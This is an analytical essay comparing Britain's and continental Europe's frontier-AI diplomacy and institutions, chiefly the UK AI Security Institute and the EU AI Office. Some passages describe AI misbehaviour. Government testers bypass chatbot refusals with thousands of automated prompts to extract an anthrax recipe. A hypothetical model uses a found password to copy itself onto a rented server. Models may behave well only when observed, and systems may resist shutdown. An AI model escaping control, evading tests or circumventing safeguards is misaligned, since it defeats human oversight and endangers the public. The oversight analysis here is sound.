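Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, at the start of the week when world leaders gather in New York for the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed it that month, including Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten, Friedrich Merz for Germany, Pedro Sánchez for Spain, Mette Frederiksen for Denmark and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Andy Burnham did not sign for Britain.

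That is the opposite of what the risk-versus-rights contrast would suggest. But governments sign or reject declarations for many reasons besides their beliefs, and Britain had several such reasons.

### The three demands

The full text of the call, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than 300 words long. It starts with the summer's incidents with AI agents and repeats warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders then make one demand each of companies, governments and the United Nations.

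They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

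Suppose governments agreed that one such threshold was the ability to attack a power grid without human help. If a company in California trained a model that could do this, the new institution would call a meeting of states, even if the model had not harmed anyone. The leaders did not propose giving the institution any power to stop the company.

It is odd to demand "mandatory" tests from companies, because only a law can make a test compulsory for all of them. The signatories did not promise to pass one. They also left out bias, discrimination and privacy. The closest they came to rights was to ask that AI comply with international law and that poorer countries share in its benefits.

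The Finnish list has 20 countries plus the Commission, although Stanciuc counted 21. Eleven are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed, so the call does not represent the whole continent. France, Italy, Poland and Sweden did not sign. Sweden had held a general election eight days earlier and may not have had a government ready to commit.

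The remaining signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, where most of the strongest models come from, did not sign, nor did Japan or India. The call stayed open to other leaders, but the published list has only the original names.

### Why Britain stayed out

The British government does not seem to have given a formal reason for not signing. It came closest in Burnham's first speech to the General Assembly, on 22 September. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI. He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 for this and to "bring together welcome initiatives from others", naming Norway's as an example. *Burnham*, in the Norwegian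 magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, also reported that remark and the criticism he had received for not signing.

Burnham implies that a broker should not take sides beforehand. The argument has some force, because a future G20 chair who had signed a rival text might find it harder to win over the governments that had refused to sign it.

Relations with Washington probably mattered too. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham was due to meet Donald Trump for the first time as prime minister on the day of the speech, and wanted to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach. A few hours before Burnham spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Burnham also had an agreement to protect, as his visit produced a British-American partnership on AI in defence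 (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said ministers want to stay "in lock step with the United States" partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. He still thought Britain should have signed the call, since the signatories were its "natural allies", and should then have offered to negotiate with Washington over how to apply it.

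His criticism is a good one. Canada and Australia, close American allies that share intelligence with Washington, both signed, as did Germany, so an alliance with the United States was not enough to keep a government away. Britain had more to lose because of the institute's access and the G20 presidency, but that access was already looking unreliable. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently declined to let the institute test its latest model before release. A government that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid annoying them, but also a reason to want compulsory testing.

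Other British politicians wanted the government to go further. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported the pressure on Burnham to sign. In his conference speech, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey proposed a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI, far more than Norway and Finland had asked for.

Another possible reason the prime minister did not sign, though no minister gave it, is that the call asks for compulsory testing before release. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed making such testing a legal requirement. That would have been more awkward if the prime minister had signed the call eleven weeks earlier.

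British ministers were plainly worried about frontier AI, which is consistent with all of these explanations. Burnham said in his UN speech that governments must heed the industry's warnings of a threat to humanity's existence. In July, two weeks before Burnham took office, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, compared the danger with nuclear weapons and urged countries to prevent an "AI Hiroshima", according to a short summary in the OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

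### The G20 plan

Burnham wants governments to respond to AI as they did to the 2008 financial crisis, by agreeing on common principles through the G20 and then putting them into their own national rules. He calls the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact", after the city region where he used to be mayor.

The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami under the American presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain then takes over the presidency, with a leaders' summit in November 2027. Its first task will be to get members to agree on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarises an analysis by Politico. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries that want to check frontier models.

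That may be too late, as Burnham has acknowledged. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes more of the letter that the institute sent him in November. The institute's scientists wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that they knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If they are right, models could change a great deal in the year before the leaders meet.

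The G20's great advantage over the Nordic call is that it includes the United States and China, neither of which Norway and Finland got on board. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but needs American and Chinese support.

The G20's disadvantage is that it normally works by consensus. In 2008 banks were failing on both sides of the Atlantic, and the American president invited the G20 leaders to Washington. Trump's position in 2026 is close to the opposite. Politico's analysis also mentions disagreements inside the British government and China's own ambitions. Five countries that signed the Nordic call belong to the G20 (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), so Burnham should find some support, but he needs to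 persuade the governments that did not sign.

### Why the Nordic countries took this up

Scandinavians were prominent in the debate about existential risk long before governments were. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other book to persuade academics and technology executives to take the subject seriously.

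Bostrom's argument depends on two ideas. The first is that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could have a trivial or harmful goal. The second is that systems with very different goals would still behave alike in some ways. A system meant to cure cancer and one meant to manufacture paperclips could both do more of their task with extra money and computers, and neither could do any of it if someone switched it off. Both therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist being shut down, even if nobody programmed them to seek power.

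Several other people in this field come from the region. Anders Sandberg, also Swedish, worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has written about these dangers for academics and the Swedish public. Max Tegmark, a physicist born in Stockholm, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter prompted the twelve MEPs to write theirs. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also co-founded the institute and helped set up a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. Part of the tradition that people think of as British was therefore the work of Swedes and an Estonian at British universities.

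This is easy to overstate, since Sweden did not sign the call and the text refers to recent break-ins, not to Bostrom's philosophy. Norway also has its own policy groups. Langsikt, an Oslo think tank concerned with long-term problems, works on the safety of advanced AI, and the Norwegian Board of Technology advises parliament on new technologies. They may have helped Norwegian politicians understand the subject, but there is no good evidence that either was behind the call.

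The leaders' own explanations were more practical. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, quotes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, calling AI a significant security risk. He wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred cooperation, so he was not asking for a pause.

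When an interviewer asked what a call like this changes, Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, more or less conceded that it does not change much. But he said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries do the leading research.

His answer helps explain why Norway and Britain behaved differently despite having similar fears. Norway has no leading developer of frontier models and no special access to models built elsewhere, so it loses little by demanding international rules, whereas Britain has privileges it could lose.

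Micaelsen announced in Copenhagen on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs digital cooperation between the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), Norway plans to follow up the September call. At the Copenhagen meeting, ministers also agreed that the region relied too heavily on a few suppliers of essential digital services. Dependence is a different concern from catastrophe, but the two are connected because a country that buys its AI from abroad has little say over how safe it is.

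Britain and Norway moved closer together on AI on 12 November, when Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in Oslo. They want the AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a government body, to share their experience of testing models. They also want to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives", presumably the G20 plan and the Nordic call, to reinforce each other.

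Safety is only part of the agreement. The first two items are computing infrastructure and defence, and others cover research policy and quantum technology. The ministers agreed only to explore these ideas, and the statement creates no legal obligations. But it shows that the disagreement in September was not a serious rift, and Norway's government evidently did not conclude that Britain was indifferent to the danger.

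### Five texts side by side

The Nordic call is one of five international texts on AI that British and continental governments have had the chance to sign since 2023.

| Text | Date | Main concern | British signature | Continental signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Yes | EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
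| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened 5 September 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, but not ratified | EU, Norway, Moldova, Switzerland and others |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No | EU, France, Germany, Norway and most others |
| Nordic call | 21 September 2026 | Human control of frontier models | No | European Commission, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
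| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Testing and control of frontier models | Yes | Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |

If Britain cared only about catastrophe, it should have signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Nordic call and the Paris Declaration, but not the other two texts. Instead, it signed the convention on human rights and did not sign the Nordic call. A simple split between Britain and the continent therefore correctly predicts three of Britain's five decisions, about as many as a coin toss would. It does worse for the continent, where several governments signed every kind of text. Five texts are too few for a proper test, and "the continent" here means whichever governments chose to sign, but the pattern does not fit a simple split.

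### The language on rights at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration is best known for its warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The 28 countries that signed it, along with the EU, also agreed that governments urgently needed to address human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection. The practical plans that followed were mostly about frontier models, so the passage on rights committed the signatories to little. It may have been a concession needed to get so many governments to agree, but Sunak's government was still willing to endorse it.

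The Commission was interested in frontier AI safety as well as rights. According to Fortune (2023), a draft of the declaration and other documents circulated before the summit showed that the Commission was pushing for an international process on frontier AI safety. It wanted the outcome to match the EU's own legislation, including on cyberattacks and loss of control.

The scientific report that came out of Bletchley also covered both concerns. As Rachovitsa describes it, the report divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Bias and loss of control both count as malfunctions, and privacy comes under effects on society.

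The texts that continental governments led in 2026 contain less about rights than Britain's 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Neither the Nordic call nor the Paris Declaration mentions human rights, bias, discrimination or privacy. These omissions don't mean that Finland or France stopped caring about those subjects, since a government can leave a subject out of a short declaration because it already has laws on it, as EU members do. But that explanation could also apply to Britain. Critics who treated the narrow agenda at Bletchley as proof that Britain neglected rights would have to say the same about France and Finland.

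### The human rights convention

The Council of Europe convention is the only one of the five that creates legal duties. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Britain belongs to it. Countries that join the convention must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. They must protect equality and privacy, offer effective remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates, and assess risks in advance. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights.

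Britain signed on the first day, as did the EU, Norway and the United States. The EU signed for its members, so France and Germany do not appear separately. On paper, Britain accepted the same rights treaty as its neighbours.

Britain gave up very little by signing the convention, because a signature only signals an intention to join and the duties begin after ratification. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but it lets each country choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector and exempts national security. Even if Britain ratified it, a British jobseeker rejected by a private employer's software would therefore get no automatic new claim.

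Research is mostly exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The negotiators were probably thinking of tests such as trying out facial recognition on the public. The exception might also cover a test in which an AI agent breaks out and steals people's data, as an agent could have done in the summer of 2026. Nobody seems to have made that argument yet.

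### Why Britain refused the Paris statement in 2025

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and Emmanuel Macron changed its focus. According to the Law Gazette, sixty countries, including China, signed the closing statement, as did the EU and the African Union. They promised to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets and limit environmental damage. A passage quoted in Computer Weekly includes safety in a long list with human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

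Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement, apparently for opposite reasons. American officials disliked phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI", and Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson said the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or address "harder questions around national security". If that was the real reason, Britain found the text too weak on the dangers it cared about, which would be good evidence for the risk-versus-rights contrast.

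There are reasons to doubt it. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the United States an "unignorable force" the day before the refusal. Keir Starmer's spokesman later insisted that he did not know the American reasons, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* quotes the official line as "This isn't about the US." Governments do not usually admit to copying an ally, so the denial proves little. The timing suggests that the United States had at least some influence.

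Critch and Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, offer a third explanation in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. They think that people attribute too much to Trump and that Britain had its own reasons to avoid a text that called for more regulation. Starmer's government had made economic growth its first priority, and its AI action plan, published the month before the summit, treated light regulation as a competitive advantage.

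They are right that British policy began to change before Trump returned to office, but a wish for growth cannot explain the whole decision. France wanted growth as much as Britain did and used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment, yet it wrote the statement. Signing the statement would not have stopped Britain from regulating lightly either, because it was non-binding. The wish for growth may have made ministers unenthusiastic about the text, and American opposition then made refusing it the easier choice. In that case, the refusal had little to do with whether they worried more about catastrophe or rights.

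The refusal was unpopular with some British organisations. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, complained in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's reputation on AI.

### France's change of subject

At the 2025 summit Macron said he wanted to "get out of the risk-opportunity dilemma". On 9 November 2026 he hosted another meeting in Paris, mostly by video, and warned that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is entirely about frontier models. Other governments call it the Paris Declaration.

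The signatories want a common way of evaluating these models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Companies that signed promised to install fail-safe mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. This promise is a direct response to the summer's incidents. Governments recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses borders.

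The French government did not give up its economic aims. The declaration opens with AI's benefits and defends open-weight models, which matter to the French company Mistral. Companies merely "acknowledge" the risk that someone will download such a model and remove its safeguards. But in 21 months, under the same president, France moved from the February 2025 statement, which hardly touched on loss of control, to one largely about it. France's priorities changed because the technology and the news did, which makes them hard to attribute to a fixed national outlook.

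Britain signed this declaration. Stanciuc's news report names only six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Its list is better evidence than a news report because it is official and the Netherlands signed the declaration. The lists of companies also differ slightly, as the news report includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and the Dutch list does not.

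### Why Burnham signed in November but not in September

The Paris Declaration came seven weeks after the Nordic call and covers many of the same topics. It cites the call approvingly as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Britain endorsed the declaration, although it had declined to sign the call.

The wording made this easier. The Nordic leaders asked for mandatory testing, while in Paris the developers agreed only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Britain's existing arrangements are voluntary, so Burnham did not have to change them. The Nordic leaders wanted to explore a new international institution, while the Paris signatories wanted to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

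The politics were also easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris, so Britain ran little risk of offending the companies whose models its scientists test. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, although the United States did not sign. Burnham had already held his first meeting with Trump.

France's behaviour supports this reading. Macron did not sign the Nordic call either, and few people would say he follows Washington's lead on AI. He was about to produce his own declaration, just as Burnham was preparing a compact. Both men seem to have preferred leading an initiative to joining someone else's, a common motive in diplomacy and unrelated to their views on AI.

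### How much a signature reveals

A missing signature is poor evidence of what a government believes. Britain's absence in September coincided with some of the strongest warnings about AI that any British prime minister has given. France followed its own absence with a declaration on loss of control.

A signature is slightly stronger evidence of concern, because a government that thought loss of control was nonsense would be unlikely to endorse a text about it. But none of the leaders who signed the Nordic call had to pass a law, spend money or stop a company from doing anything. Signing committed the EU members and the Commission to even less, because they already had the AI Act and were largely asking the rest of the world to catch up with EU law. For British ministers, endorsing the same sentence about compulsory testing would have been a new commitment.

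Signatures also depend on who is in office. The United States signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the human rights convention under Joe Biden, but President Donald Trump now rejects international control of AI altogether. Those signatures are not evidence that Trump's government worries about algorithmic bias.

These reservations apply equally to both sides of the Channel. Anyone who dismisses the German and Spanish signatures on the Nordic call as empty words must also dismiss the British signature at Bletchley, which is the source of much of Britain's reputation. The five texts establish only that, by the end of 2026, the governments of Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries other than Sweden had each publicly backed at least one text that treats control of frontier AI as an urgent problem, and that Britain had signed but not ratified the main treaty on AI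 and human rights.

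## Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office compared

A government's institutions are better evidence of its priorities than the declarations it signs, because it has to fund and direct them for years. They also provide the best case for a real split between Britain and the EU. Britain's main AI body is the AI Security Institute, whose scientists try to make advanced models do dangerous things, and which ministers have told not to focus on bias. The EU's is the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission that enforces a law on safety and fundamental rights. Britain and the EU would probably have built bodies like these if Britain saw AI mainly as a possible catastrophe and the EU saw it mainly as a threat to rights.

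Britain's reputation for both AI safety expertise and lenient AI policy appears in a Danish newspaper article from 1 December. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) presents the AI Security Institute's staff as the people who know most about AI safety in the world, and a photo caption calls British AI policy more lenient than the rest of Europe's.

### A laboratory and a regulator

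Rishi Sunak founded the institute in November 2023, after the heads of three AI companies told him that the pace of progress surprised even them. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework", he says in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute tests models, briefs ministers and pays for research on solutions, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to have that power.

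The AI Office has a much wider purpose. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it promotes the development and use of trustworthy AI while guaranteeing people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Gao lists the articles of the AI Act that give it power over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order a company to correct problems (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

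| | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict sales and impose fines |
| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | €46.5 million in initial funding |
| Total staff | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 125 |
| Frontier specialists | More than 100 technical staff | About 40 people in the AI safety unit |
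| Who can apply | Almost any nationality, for many technical jobs | EU citizens |
| Access before release | If the company agrees | Can request it by law |
| Main publications | Test results, research papers and free testing software | Codes of practice, guidelines and official forms |

Some of these figures are uncertain or hard to compare. The New York Times's figure of "roughly 100 employees" for the institute probably counts only technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites a think tank, the Center for Future Generations, for the AI Office's €46.5 million, and compares it with the £100 million that the institute started with. A comparison of current annual budgets might look different. Sources also vary on the size of the EU's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had 36 people in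 July, and it had about 40 by late September. McNeil wrote that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies, but these may largely be the same people, so adding the numbers could count them twice.

On any of these counts, Britain has at least twice as many specialists in frontier risk as the Commission. Britain's latest spending has the same priorities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million under "AI security": £165 million for biological threats, £120 million for the institute and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes. None of this money is for finding or correcting biased algorithms. That work falls to general regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which have many other duties.

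The small size of the EU's safety unit is weaker evidence of its priorities, because the Commission has struggled to fill jobs. In 2025 it advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while the British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000. The Commission also takes months to recruit and is under pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many of these experts preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, although at least one researcher went the other way. But the Commission could have asked for more posts. Axel Voss wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, far more than the Commission proposed.

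### What the British scientists have found

The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it tells companies what it has found so that they can try to fix the weaknesses.

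Other tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards. In one, the model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published results six days after the announcement.

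The AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in their ability to carry out cyber attacks. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025, but four to seven months for recent Chinese models. If this holds, a dangerous ability that the institute finds in a closed model may be free to download half a year later, so even strong safeguards on closed models give governments little time to prepare.

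The AI Office has produced much less science than Britain's AI Security Institute and much more law. Its job includes developing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, but its best-known publication is the code of practice for general-purpose models. Outsiders cannot easily check the quality of either body's full work, because the institute shares much of its research only with companies and selected government agencies.

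### The change of name in February 2025

When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said the institute's work would not change. Both statements could be true only if the institute had never done much work on bias.

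Rachovitsa makes a good case that the change was real. The institute dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare" from its public material, and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", which she calls obscure. Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members refused. Rachovitsa expected the new research agenda to leave little room for work on how AI affects society.

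In December 2025, *Science* published a study of political persuasion by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about more than 700 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to each person had a smaller effect. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

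That same month the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered emotional reliance on chatbots. In a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. The institute still lists "human influence" among its research areas and worries that AI could reduce people's autonomy. Digital rights campaigners would recognise that concern, though the institute doesn't describe it in terms of rights.

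Neither project is about discrimination, however. Suppose a chatbot gives worse advice on depression to people who write in Nigerian English. The survey could measure how many of them depend on it, but only a study of bias would show that their advice was worse. So ministers removed discrimination, the harm most closely associated with the rights side of the contrast, from the institute's work, but the institute kept studying several other effects on ordinary people.

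Ministers may have had diplomatic reasons for choosing that word. Days earlier in Paris, JD Vance had insisted that AI "must remain free from ideological bias", by which he meant political slant more than unfair treatment of minorities. Niestadt saw the new name as one of several signs that Britain was moving closer to Washington, but noted that it did not make discrimination by AI legal in Britain. The institute depends on American companies for its access, so ministers had reason to avoid a word that annoyed the American government. Whatever their motive, the instruction affected what government scientists would study.

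### Who does what inside the AI Office

Only one of the AI Office's six units does work similar to the British institute's, so comparing the institute with the whole Office is misleading. The AI safety unit identifies systemic risks in the most capable models and looks for ways to reduce them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The regulation and compliance unit tries to get every member state to apply the Act in the same way, and handles investigations and penalties, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?* The other four promote robotics, innovation, AI for social purposes, and AI in health. Most of the units therefore exist to help Europe build and use AI, an aim outside the contrast between risk and rights.

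A lead scientific adviser helps with model testing. The AI Office's scientific panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The AI Office does little of the everyday work on fundamental rights. It shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, a Spanish jobseeker who suspects that recruitment software is biased will normally complain to a Spanish authority. The AI Office exercises its powers most directly over the developers of general-purpose models.

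Another part of the Commission can also deal with harms from chatbots. Uuk summarises an analysis that Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface wrote after the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Böswald considers that law the main tool against the risks that the way ChatGPT works poses to minors, elections and fundamental rights. She thinks the AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies train models, and she wants the teams enforcing the two laws to connect their risk assessments. A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably concern the Digital Services Act team first, whereas in Britain the AI Security Institute already studies this kind of dependence.

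### What national institutes add

France is the only EU country in either Rachovitsa's or The New York Times's list of AI safety institutes. Its institute, INESIA, links LNE and Inria with ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The economy ministry and the secretariat for defence and national security, which reports to the prime minister, steer it jointly. Its tasks include analysing risks to national security and testing the reliability of AI products. France, like Britain, therefore put its AI institute close to its security services.

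INESIA can't fine or restrain developers of frontier models, because the AI Act gives those powers to the Commission. It can offer specialists from LNE, who know how to test AI systems, and from ANSSI, who know how real attackers behave. If the Commission could call on them, its own shortage of specialists would matter less. Virkkunen has asked for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But most member states have nothing like INESIA to contribute, though the proposed Dutch institute would help.

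### Loss of control in each system

Suppose a developer in California finishes training a new model. During a test, the model finds a password left in a file, copies itself to a rented server and keeps working there.

The British institute might discover this tendency before release if the developer lets it test the model. Its researchers study how well models can copy themselves, manipulate people and evade human control. They also study whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, because a model that behaves well only when observed could pass every test and still be dangerous. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told Greenberg that "misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

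It is unclear how much the researchers can see. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that institute staff do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. Perhaps companies describe their general methods and withhold the details. They can also refuse access altogether, as Anthropic did with one model in 2026.

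In the EU, the developer has to look for this danger itself. The AI Office can check its work, but the developer will nearly always know first. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and can hire outside experts to do it. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including on loss of control.

Nobody in Britain would have to report the escape, as the business committee complained. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office says the government's cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the escaped model attacked a British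 water company, the company would have to report it, but the bill would not require the Californian developer to do so.

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The code of practice gives its signatories five days to make a first report if a model copies itself out of their control, and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something can use the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool. However, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could reply that the Act doesn't cover tests before release.

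If the developer still wants to release the model, no British authority has a power designed to prevent the release. The institute could warn the company and tell ministers, who could complain in public. The Commission could require the company to reduce the risk, and could restrict or withdraw the model if it did not. But the company does not need permission to launch, so the Commission could prevent a release only if it learned of the danger, gathered evidence and acted in time.

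Even then, the Commission would only take the model off the EU market. The copy on the rented server would keep running, and so would the original in California. The threat of losing customers in 27 countries may still persuade a company to be more careful before a model escapes.

### Expertise in London, power in Brussels

People who know both bodies often say that Britain has more expertise and the EU has more legal power. This is broadly right, but both advantages are less secure than they sound.

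British expertise depends partly on access to models, which companies can withdraw, and partly on staff who took large pay cuts to work for the government, some of them leaving packages worth millions. The institute is well placed to recruit such people because it has a £1.5 billion share of public computing power, or at least priority access to it, and can offer them work on unreleased models. Losing access to those models would make both testing and recruitment harder.

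The institute also has more influence than its lack of legal powers suggests. In November, Burnham quoted to MPs a warning from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), though they remained "highly uncertain" of it, The Straits Times reported. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He asked companies to be transparent, but did not require it, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

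The Commission, by contrast, can demand a company's test results, but it needs skilled people to tell whether the tests were any good. If it took the AI Office's staff three months to reproduce an attack that the British team managed in six hours, the model could have millions of users before the Commission had a case. The Office can get some expertise from its scientific panel, contractors and national institutes. It has also begun to use its authority, and Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, found its first information requests much more demanding than its earlier, cooperative approach. It has not yet ordered a company to change or withdraw a model under these powers, so nobody knows how well they work against a company that resists.

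Based on the loss-of-control example, I'm inclined to think Britain would gain more from even modest legal powers than the EU would from another 40 employees, because Britain already has people who could use those powers.

### A difference of framing or of method?

The best argument that the two bodies reflect different ideas about harm is the February 2025 instruction from ministers that the British institute leave out bias. A laboratory without legal powers can study recruitment software as easily as anthrax recipes, so ministers could have kept bias in the institute's remit. The Commission, by contrast, listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents when it announced in July 2026 that enforcement was beginning. This difference in framing affects which harms each body's staff are allowed to work on.

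The best argument that Britain and the EU differ in method is that Britain refused to regulate developers before it became concerned about catastrophe. Ritchie and colleagues quote a government paper of July 2022 saying that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Officials then worried mainly about harms such as bias. A year later they were more worried about catastrophe, but they still did not regulate developers. Ministers' fears cannot explain the approach if it stayed the same when those fears changed so much.

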